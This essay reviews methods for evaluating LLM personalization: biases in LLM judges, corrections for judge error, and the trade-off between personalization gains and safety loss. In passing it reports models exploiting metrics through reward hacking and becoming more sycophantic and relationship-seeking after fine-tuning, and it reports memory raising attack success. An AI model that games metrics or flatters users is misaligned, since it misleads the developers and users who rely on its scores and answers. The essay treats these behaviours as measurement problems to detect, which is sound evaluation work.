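One possible reason for the inflation is that some LLM judges give higher ratings to visibly personalized responses. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find responses that openly mentioned a user attribute, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", and compared their ratings with those of the other responses. Human annotators' ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated responses with mentions significantly higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, close to the human result, while Claude rated them 0.39 points lower.

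The models that mentioned profile attributes more often when writing also tended to reward mentions more when judging, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of its responses. Zhang and colleagues report p = 0.04, but there were only five models, and an exact two-sided test gives 0.08. Responses with mentions may also differ in other ways, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the mention. If the pattern holds, a model that often mentions the profile will get an inflated score from a judge that does the same, and the score won't show how much of the gain comes from this inflation.

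### A study with 90% agreement

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild*, report much better agreement. They fine-tuned small LLMs to personalize answers and tested them on URS Bench, a 2024 collection of user queries. In the original benchmark, an LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues added a user profile to the judge's input.

To check the LLM judge, nine computer science graduate students compared pairs of responses to the same query and profile and chose the one that was "more personalized and useful". They gave 419 judgments. The judge's choice matched the majority vote on 90.14% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.80.

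The paper doesn't report how many pairs there were or how many students judged each one. Nine people can't all have judged every pair, because 419 isn't divisible by nine. The smallest number of pairs that gives 90.14% is 71, with 64 matches. With that few pairs, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

No user could have confirmed the judge's choices, because the profiles came from people's posts on Bluesky, a social network, while the queries came from a separate source, URS Bench. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had also extracted the profiles and written the personalized answers used for training, so it may well favor similar answers from other models. One of those training answers responds to a request for cat names by suggesting "Cortisol", a reference to the user's work in intensive care.

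Li and colleagues reduced this concern by rescoring the responses with a judge from another family, Qwen3-235B. The two judges ranked the models almost identically (Spearman 0.945), but their scores differed by about a point on average. That difference is larger than many of the gains in the study, so scores from different judges aren't comparable, although the rankings may be.

### Why the results differ

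The findings of the two studies could both be right, because the questions and the responses were different. The students chose the response that was more personalized and useful, and a response can look more personalized just by openly using the profile. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators which response they preferred given one attribute, and let them answer that they had no preference.

The students probably had easier comparisons too. Their pairs came from two small LLMs before and after fine-tuning, which raised the judge's average score for one of them from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues compared responses that an LLM wrote with and without being given a few attributes, so both were often good answers to the same question.

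The agreement statistics also measure different things. A judge that exaggerates every gain can still agree with people on every choice between two responses, so 90% agreement doesn't rule out the inflation that Zhang and colleagues found. A majority vote removes some of the noise in individual human judgments.

Both studies used third-party raters, so the choice of raters explains less of the gap than the other differences do. However, nine graduate students from one field may have more similar tastes than three crowd workers.

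*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the accuracy of LLM judges depends heavily on whether they compare responses or score them one at a time. It contains 403 scenarios, each with a user's conversation history, a new request, a response that uses the history correctly and a response with a planted error. The flawed response ignores a relevant preference, applies an irrelevant one, relies on outdated information or gives a preference the wrong weight. When LLM judges saw both responses together, they picked the correct one in 89% of pairs. When they scored each response on its own, the correct one got the higher score in only 63% of pairs, and the two tied in 36%.

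In the same study, two people and five LLMs labeled single responses as using the history correctly, too little or too much. On a sample of 100 scenarios, the people caught 94.4% of the responses that ignored a relevant preference, and the best LLM caught 63.9%, though the paper omits some results for one of the five. The LLMs often noticed a problem but got its direction wrong, labeling 27% of these responses as using the history too much. The people caught 56% of the cases of excessive use, compared with 70% for the same LLM, but they wrongly flagged only 5.5% of the correct responses, compared with its 26%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history for the judges barely helped.

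Other recent studies address narrower or broader questions. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examines whether an assistant knows a user's preference and acts on it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a judge with detailed guidelines to grade how badly an assistant misuses remembered preferences. *Puda* (2026) compares an LLM with eight people who rated how well outputs matched a user's preferences. The table orders the studies roughly from questions about the text to questions about the user.

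| Study | What the judge decided | Who checked it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Know It, Act on It* | Whether the response acts on a preference | Majority of three annotators | Kappa 0.84 |
| *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* | How badly the response misuses preferences | Human experts | Weighted kappa 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues | Which response is more personalized and useful | Majority of graduate students | 90%, kappa 0.80 |
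| *Puda* | How well the output matches preferences | Average of eight people | Correlation 0.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which response is better given an attribute | Average of three annotators | Spearman 0.11–0.38 |
| Dong and colleagues | Which option the user chose | The user | 59–73% for GPT-4, without the Reddit data |

Agreement seems to be lower when judges are asked about the user than when they are asked about the text. This pattern is rough because the studies differ in their models, tasks and statistics. It fits what Balepur and colleagues found with MyScholarQA, where LLM judges predicted real users' complaints no better than a constant guess. Although a high kappa on whether a response follows a preference is good evidence on that question, it is weak evidence that the user is happier.

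### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator can estimate how inflated a judge is by having people label a sample of the same comparisons. Two numbers matter. The true-positive rate is the share of real wins that the judge counts as wins. The false-positive rate is the share of all other comparisons, meaning ties and losses, that it also counts as wins. The judge's reported win rate is then

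reported = true-positive rate × true win rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true win rate)

and solving for the true win rate gives

true win rate = (reported − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

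Suppose a judge reports an 80% win rate for an adapted model. On the labeled sample, it catches 90% of the true wins and wrongly awards 60% of the rest. The true rate is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.67

Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 667 are real wins. The judge counts 600 of these as wins, along with 200 of the other 333, so the reported win rate is 80%. An adapted model that really won half the time would get 75% from this judge, so 80% is only 5 points above no gain, not 30. The judge's false-positive rate of 60% is high but not absurd. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured 43% for GPT-5.4 when it judged recommendations with information about the user's persona.

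The corrected figure is much less certain than the reported one. Suppose the judge's 80% comes from 1,000 comparisons, and people labeled another 200, of which 133 were wins and 67 were not. The standard error combines the uncertainty in all three rates and divides it by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates:

√(0.00016 + 0.00030 + 0.00040) / 0.30 = 0.098

The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the adapted model is no better. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small.

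The 200 human labels alone would have given a better estimate. If people judged the adapted model the winner in 133 of 200 comparisons, its win rate is 67%, with an interval of about 60% to 73%. The evaluator can also use the judge's verdicts to reduce the noise in the human win rate, an approach called prediction-powered inference. With this weak judge, the 1,000 verdicts help only about as much as 23 extra human labels. If the judge's false-positive rate were 20% instead of 60%, they would help about as much as 140.

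The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when an evaluator wants to reuse one labeled sample for several models. Reuse assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them, which is doubtful for personalization. If a new model mentions the profile more often and the judge rewards mentions, the judge's false-positive rate will be higher than in the old sample and the correction will be too small.

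The correction also can't improve on its labels. If third-party raters supplied them, the result is an estimate of what those raters would say. Estimating what users prefer requires labels from the users themselves.

### Checks before trusting a judge

The evaluator can apply the wrong-user control to the judge by swapping the profile. The judge rates the same two responses using the profile of Ben, who should again have interests similar to Ana's. If the adapted response scores 0.8 points above the baseline with Ana's profile and 0.6 with Ben's, most of the 0.8-point gain is not specific to Ana. The judge should also score the responses with no profile, because Ben's profile could itself lower the scores.

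To test whether a judge rewards mentions of the profile, the evaluator can add one to the baseline's response, such as "Since you work as a nurse, here is a clear summary", and leave the rest unchanged. The edited response shouldn't score much higher than the original, since the people in Zhang and colleagues' study hardly cared about mentions. If it scores 0.5 points above the baseline and the adapted model scores 0.6 above, the evaluator has little evidence of real adaptation. Because only the added sentence differs, this test also avoids the confounding in comparisons of naturally written responses.

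Overuse of the profile needs its own test, because a judge who checks whether a response fits the profile may not consider whether the profile is relevant to the question. For example, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models framed a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*. Some test prompts should therefore have answers that don't depend on the profile, and the judge should prefer the unpersonalized answer on these.

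As with win rates, the judge shouldn't come from the same model family as the LLM that wrote the responses, the profiles or the training data. Even then, LLM judges can agree with each other and share the same error. When Zhang and colleagues asked LLMs and human annotators which attributes were relevant to a prompt, the LLMs agreed with each other more (kappa 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but agreed with the annotators much less (0.30). A panel of LLM judges would have looked reliable on this task while marking at least twice as many attributes relevant as people did.

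The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its ratings. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge given a persona compared pairs of answers using four prompts. All four favored the same side on only 54–55% of persona pairs, and the judge leaned toward whichever answer came first. Repeating the same prompt gave almost the same result each time, so testing consistency that way would have made the judge look more reliable than it was. Averaging over all four prompts gave much more stable scores. Narrow questions may also help. Spohn and colleagues have the judge rate one style trait at a time, such as how elaborate a response is, on a scale where neither end is better. This leaves less room for the judge's general opinion of quality to affect the rating.

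The most informative check is to compare the judge with the people the profiles describe. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) generated profiles from participants' listening histories and had them rate the recommendations without knowing which model made them. A judge that read the short profile matched their ratings about as well as one that read the full history. The same design would work for chatbots. Twenty users could each compare ten pairs of answers to their own questions, which would give 200 labels, although these would carry somewhat less information than 200 labels from different people.

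## Setting the gain against the loss of safety

A developer may accept a small loss of safety in return for a large benefit to users. The safety loss per point of gain puts a number on the exchange:

cost per point = fall in the safety score / personalization gain

Suppose adapting a model to Ana lowers its safety score from 92 to 87, and the developer reports a 10-point gain over the untouched model on her test. That is a loss of 5/10, or 0.5, safety points per point of gain. The evaluator then runs a wrong-user control and finds that the model adapted to Ben also beats the untouched model on Ana's test, by 6 points. Only 4 points of the gain are specific to Ana. The safety loss is still 5 points, so the model loses 5/4, or 1.25, safety points per point of gain specific to her, two and a half times the original figure.

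The 4-point gain is also an estimate. If its 95% interval runs from 1 to 7, the safety loss per point of gain lies between about 0.7 (5/7) and 5, even if the safety loss is exactly 5.

The gain and the loss in the ratio should be measured against the same baseline model. The 1.25 assumes that a shared model would deliver the other 6 points without any loss of safety. If the shared model would lower the safety score by 3, per-user adaptation adds 4 points of gain and only 2 of loss, and the ratio is 0.5 again. The safety measure also needs the same wrong-user control as the gain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing the user's own profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Another person's past conversations raised the rate too, while a long generic text lowered it slightly. Some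 of the harm from stored conversations therefore doesn't depend on whose conversations they are.

### A small, noisy denominator

The interval for the ratio of safety loss to gain, 0.7 to 5, is lopsided because the gain is in the denominator. If the gain is 7 points instead of 4, the ratio falls by about 0.5, but if the gain is 1 point, the ratio rises by 3.75. Uncertainty about the safety loss matters much less. If the loss is 5 points give or take 2, Edgar Fieller's 1954 method for the interval of a ratio gives a range of 0.6 to 5.1, hardly wider than before. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to measure the gain more precisely. Four times as many users would halve the gain's interval to 2.5–5.5, and the ratio would then lie between 0.9 and 2.

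If the gain's interval includes zero, the ratio of safety loss to gain has no upper limit. With a safety loss of 5, a gain of 0.1 gives a ratio of 50, and a gain of zero makes the ratio undefined. A negative gain makes the ratio negative, so a method that worsens both safety and fit would rank among the best in any table sorted by this ratio. The ratio is also negative for a method that improves both, as a student profile might in *CASTLE*, where profiles raised safety scores. Because the ratio can't distinguish these two cases, it should always appear with the gain and the loss.

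Averaging the ratio over users is even worse. If three users each lose 5 points of safety and gain 8, 4 and 0.1 points, their ratios of loss to gain are 0.6, 1.25 and 50, and the average is 17. Dividing the average loss by the average gain gives 1.24, which describes the group much better.

### Picking the method with the largest gain

Developers usually compare several methods and keep the one with the largest measured gain, which biases the ratio of safety loss to gain downward. Suppose five methods all have a true gain of 4 points and a safety loss of 5, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 1.5. The largest of the five measured gains will average about 5.7, so the developer will report a ratio of about 0.87 when the true ratio is 1.25. Picking the method with the lowest ratio is riskier, since it favors methods whose gain was overestimated and also methods whose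 safety loss was underestimated.

The errors may not be random. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on per-user reward models, warns that personalization can make reward hacking worse, because a model trained on a few narrow choices is easier to exploit. The method with the largest gain may then be the one that best exploited the metric, and more test data of the same kind would only confirm its lead. Measuring the chosen method again on new users or new prompts corrects for random errors, but errors from reward hacking require a different judge, ideally the users themselves.

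### Gains on different scales

The benefit of one point of gain depends on the measure. A safety loss of 0.5 per point means something different for held-out accuracy, a win rate and a five-point rating of fit, and no formula converts one into another. A gain in accuracy may not improve the generated text, as Rezk and colleagues found when they used reward models to guide an LLM.

Safety measures have the same problem. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that remember their users, scores sycophancy from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 1 (complete resistance). In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, an LLM judge rates a personalized response from 1 (heavily skewed toward the user's stated preference) to 5 (as balanced as the generic response). A personalized response can therefore match the generic one but never score higher, so errors by the judge can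 only add to the measured loss, which can inflate the numerator.

Relative changes make comparison even harder. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo and colleagues) reports that harmless memories of a user raised attack success, the share of harmful requests that an agent answers harmfully, by between 15.8% and 243.7% of its starting rate. For GPT-4o with a memory system called MemU, the rate rose from 14.5% to 29.3%, which is 14.8 points or 102%. For the small model Qwen3-8B with A-Mem, it rose from 8.6% to 22.2%, which is 13.6 points or 158%. The agent with the larger relative rise had the smaller rise in points. The paper also gives the raw rates, so readers can use either measure, but calculating the loss of safety per point of personalization gain requires the change in points.

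Dividing each gain by the room for personalization partly corrects the mismatch between gains. If a shared model predicts 64% of choices and the noise ceiling is 80%, the room is 16 points, and a 4-point gain fills a quarter of it. This at least shows whether a small gain comes from a weak method or from a dataset with little room for improvement.

The share depends on a ceiling that is uncertain. The only direct repeat test on LLM responses put it somewhere between 68% and 80%, and with a ceiling of 68% the same 4-point gain would fill all the available room. Per-user reward scores have no ceiling, and for win rates the ceiling is the rate that a perfectly adapted model would reach, which nobody knows. The share also leaves out the size of the room, which users care about. A gain of 4 points out of a possible 16 and a gain of half a point out of a possible 2 are both a quarter, so a 5-point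 safety loss would look equally justified for either.

### The safety results of Dong and colleagues

The best-known figures for both the gain and the loss of safety come from Dong and colleagues. They took a reward model already trained to favor safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned it on each user's choices. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested the models on RewardBench, a general benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses in safety, reasoning and chat. Unlike the similarly named benchmarks described earlier, it involves no particular users. The table gives accuracy on the users' own pairs and the RewardBench safety score, both in percent.

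| Reward model | Personal-LLM: accuracy | Safety | P-SOUPS: accuracy | Safety | Reddit TL;DR: accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 62 | 92 | 51 | 92 | 65 | 92 |
| Shared | 73 | 83 | 49 | 70 | 63 | 87 |
| User ID added to the prompt | 72 | 83 | 50 | 70 | 66 | 93 |
| Separate model for each user | 77 | 88 | 66 | 82 | 65 | 93 |

Compared with the pre-trained model, separate per-user models gained 15 points of accuracy on each synthetic dataset but lost 4 points of safety on Personal-LLM and 10 on P-SOUPS. That is a loss of 0.27 and 0.67 points of safety for each point of accuracy gained. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, accuracy stayed the same and safety rose by a point, so this ratio can't be calculated. Dong and colleagues call the loss a "personalization tax" and conclude that optimizing for individuals can damage a model's general abilities.

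The shared model in the table lost more safety than the per-user models on every dataset, though. It dropped 9 points on Personal-LLM, 22 on P-SOUPS and 5 on TL;DR. With the shared model as the baseline, per-user training improved both accuracy and safety on all three. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a safety-trained model on data that have little to do with safety. Contradictory choices may add to the loss, since the shared model and the one with user IDs, which learned nothing useful from the opposed users of P-SOUPS, lost the most there. This is a guess, because the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. For a developer who would otherwise leave the pre-trained model alone, the safety loss still counts against per-user training.

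Dong and colleagues' headline figure is hard to trace to their results. The abstract reports up to 20% "safety misalignment", and the introduction reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks. In the appendix, separate per-user models lose at most 10 points on safety, and their largest loss on any part of RewardBench is 20 points, on chat (from 96 to 76). The model with user IDs lost 22 points on safety, but so did the shared model. Treating 20 points as the safety loss from personalization would probably overstate it by a factor of two.

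A mismatched gain can also make the safety loss look smaller by comparison. On P-SOUPS, the per-user models in this table are 66% accurate, but the paper's main results give 80% with the most training data. Dividing the 10-point safety loss by that larger gain, 29 points instead of 15, would halve the safety loss per point of accuracy gained, to 0.34. The two accuracy figures evidently come from different training runs, and the table has no safety score for the 80% model. None of the safety scores has an interval. Both the gain and the loss were measured on reward models, so neither shows what an adapted chatbot would write.

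### What a gain from synthetic users can justify

Large gains appeared only in datasets with artificial users. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such datasets simplify human preferences but defend them as controlled tests of how methods behave. This defense is fair for comparing methods, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a real loss of safety is worth accepting.

On P-SOUPS, the per-user models closed 15 of the 49 points between the pre-trained model's accuracy and a perfect score, or 31%. With real people, an existing reward model might start at about 64%, as on Community Alignment, and the ceiling might lie between 68% and 80%. Closing 31% of that smaller gap would add roughly 1.2 to 4.9 points of accuracy. If safety still fell by 10 points, each point of accuracy gained would mean losing roughly 2 to 8 points of safety, compared with 0.67 on the synthetic data. Both the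 31% and the 10-point loss are doubtful for real users, who may be harder to learn from, and whose data may do less damage to safety if it contains less conflict, as on TL;DR.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each of the 530 participants. The simulation recovered the overall order of the four models, but its individual judgments matched the participants' far less well than people's own repeated judgments match each other. It also exaggerated the tendency to favor a response because of its position on the screen. A simulation that gets the order right can help a developer choose a method to test on people. But calculating the safety lost per point of gain requires the size of the gain, and an average of such judgments is weak evidence of that.

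Testing personalization on synthetic users doesn't reduce the safety loss measured on a benchmark of harmful requests. A developer can reasonably use synthetic users to reject a method, because a method that fails with perfectly consistent users is unlikely to work with real ones. But to justify a loss of safety, the gain needs to be measured with real people.

### Studies that measure both

Few studies measure both the gain from personalization and the loss of safety. Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, observe that evaluations of agents with long-term memory typically measure usefulness or the risk of attack, but not both. Among studies of adaptation to individuals, *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026) measures a gain and a safety quantity on the same outputs, as do the studies by Dong and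 colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues tried seven ways to match the toxicity of an LLM's answers to what each PRISM participant tolerates, without fine-tuning the LLM.

| | Dong and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Diaconescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain metric | Held-out accuracy | Users' choices, ratings and rankings | How close an answer's toxicity is to that of the response the user preferred |
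| Baseline | Pre-trained reward model, with a shared model alongside | Untouched model and a model tuned on pooled preferences | Untouched model |
| Judge | Recorded choices, from artificial users on two of three datasets | The users, without knowing which model was which | A toxicity classifier, Perspective API |
| Interval | None beside the safety scores | Significance tests | Standard deviation over three random seeds |
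| Safety measure | RewardBench safety score | Sycophancy and relationship-seeking | The same toxicity scores |
| Circular? | No | No, but users reward the traits that count as harm | Partly: the user's profile and the score come from one classifier |

Diaconescu and colleagues tried to avoid circularity by keeping Perspective API out of the methods and steering the text with another classifier. But the user profiles given to the methods still came from Perspective scores, so some of Perspective's errors could make a method look better than it is.

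All seven methods brought toxicity closer to the user's target, by 28% to 47%. The largest improvement, 47.4% with a standard deviation of 7.0, came from putting a safety instruction and a few examples in the prompt. Diaconescu and colleagues then checked whether each method reduced toxicity most in the categories that bothered the particular user, and compared the results with those from shuffled profiles. The prompt method was among the least personalized of the seven because it mostly made the text milder for everyone. Adaptation probably improved safety here, the reverse of the usual worry, but the measured gain was misleading in the same way because it was largely generic. Choosing the method with the largest gain would have meant choosing one of the least personalized, which also did worst on a test of general knowledge.

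The study by Kirk and colleagues has the strongest gain measure in the table, but it raises a problem that a better judge can't fix. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in the short term, so the harm itself raises the measured gain. If 2 of the 4 points in the worked example came from flattery, only 2 points of real benefit remain, and the ratio of safety loss to gain is 2.5. The ratio understates the harm here because it treats loss and gain as separate quantities.

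The loss of safety can be as uncertain as the gain from personalization. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) associates memory profiles with more agreement, though not in every model. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalization did not significantly change how often eight of nine models accepted a user's wrong answer to factual questions. Whether safety appears to improve or worsen can also depend on the benchmark. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a training method that suppresses an unwanted trait by adjusting a model's internal activity. Suppressing sycophancy shifted safety scores slightly up or down, depending on the model and the benchmark. This method didn't adapt models to individuals, but a developer who tests a personalized model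 on only one benchmark runs the same risk of misjudging the direction of the change.

Al-Tawaha and Gu (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, followed agents with memory through long series of unrelated tasks and found that safety violations caused by memory tended to rise as the series went on. A 5-point loss measured in the first week may therefore be larger after a year. The gain may also grow as the agent learns more about its user, so the gain and the loss need to be measured when the memory is the same age.

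### Weighing the loss or fixing a floor

People who weigh safety against benefit consider the safety lost per point of gain the right kind of measure, though a noisy one, because every useful system carries some risk and refusing any loss would rule out adaptations that help users a great deal. *CSULoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning in general, takes this approach by combining changes in usefulness and in attack success into one safety-adjusted score. The combined score guards against judging methods by usefulness alone. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method with the highest usefulness, 86.8% on an instruction-following test, also let through half of the attacks.

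It is better to compare the gain with the loss of safety as a difference than as a ratio. Suppose the developer decides in advance to give up at most 1 point of safety for each point of gain, so that the net benefit is the gain minus the loss. With the reported gain, the net benefit is 10 − 5 = 5, and the adaptation goes ahead. With the user-specific gain, it is 4 − 5 = −1, with an interval from −4 to 2, so the evidence leans against the adaptation but is not conclusive. The interval for the difference stays finite even when the gain is close to zero, whereas the interval for a ratio may not. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose how much safety to give up for each point of gain. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that a weighted sum of two rewards needs careful tuning when their numerical scales differ, and the scales of personalization metrics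 differ a great deal.

The other view is that no gain justifies falling below a certain level of safety, so the developer sets a minimum safety score and looks for the largest gain among the models that meet it. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) takes a similar approach to training chat assistants, maximizing helpfulness while requiring a high chance of refusal for unsafe requests and a low chance for safe ones. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) likewise maximizes preference subject to a safety constraint. For per-user reward models, *One Adapts to Any* suggests a shared safety model that filters or constrains what the personal reward would allow.

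With a floor of 90, the model in the worked example fails because its safety score is 87, whether its gain is 4, 10 or 40 points. An overestimated gain can't make up for a safety score below the floor, which is the rule's main advantage when the gain is hard to measure. Safety must still be measured well, but this is easier in one respect than measuring the gain, because the developer can test thousands of harmful requests without finding more users. The lower end of the safety score's interval should be above the floor, so that a model is unlikely to pass by luck.

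A floor does not limit losses above it. A model that falls from 97 to 91 for a gain of half a point passes, although its failure rate has tripled from 3% to 9%. Overstated gains do harm in this range because they can make such losses look worthwhile. The choice of floor is also a judgment about acceptable harm, and a developer who expects large benefits may set it lower. Evaluators can combine the two views by first rejecting every model below the floor and then weighing the rest by net benefit.

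The safety lost per point of personalization gain also depends on how the system is designed. Zang and colleagues, who tested 11 LLMs, found that usefulness and the risk of poisoned memories both grew as agents retrieved more, but that some changes to how an agent manages its memories affected one without affecting the other. A large loss of safety per point may therefore be a reason to change the method before giving up either safety or personalization.

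### A reporting checklist

A developer who sets a personalization gain beside a safety loss should report:

1. The gain in points, with its metric and baseline, and a 95% interval from resampling whole users. The report should say what the interval leaves out, as *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* does when it notes that its intervals don't cover variation between training runs.
2. The result of a wrong-user control for the gain and for the safety measure.
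3. Who judged the outputs, what the judge knew about the user, any correction for the judge's errors, and whether the reward model or profile that shaped the outputs also scored them.
4. Whether the users were real, and an estimate of the room for personalization if one exists.
5. Safety scores before and after adaptation, in points, for the same models and settings that produced the gain, on more than one benchmark.
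6. How many methods and settings the developer tried, and the gain of the chosen one on data that played no part in the choice.
7. The cost per point with its interval, or a plain statement that the gain's interval includes zero.
8. The safety floor and the date on which the developer set it, which should precede the results.
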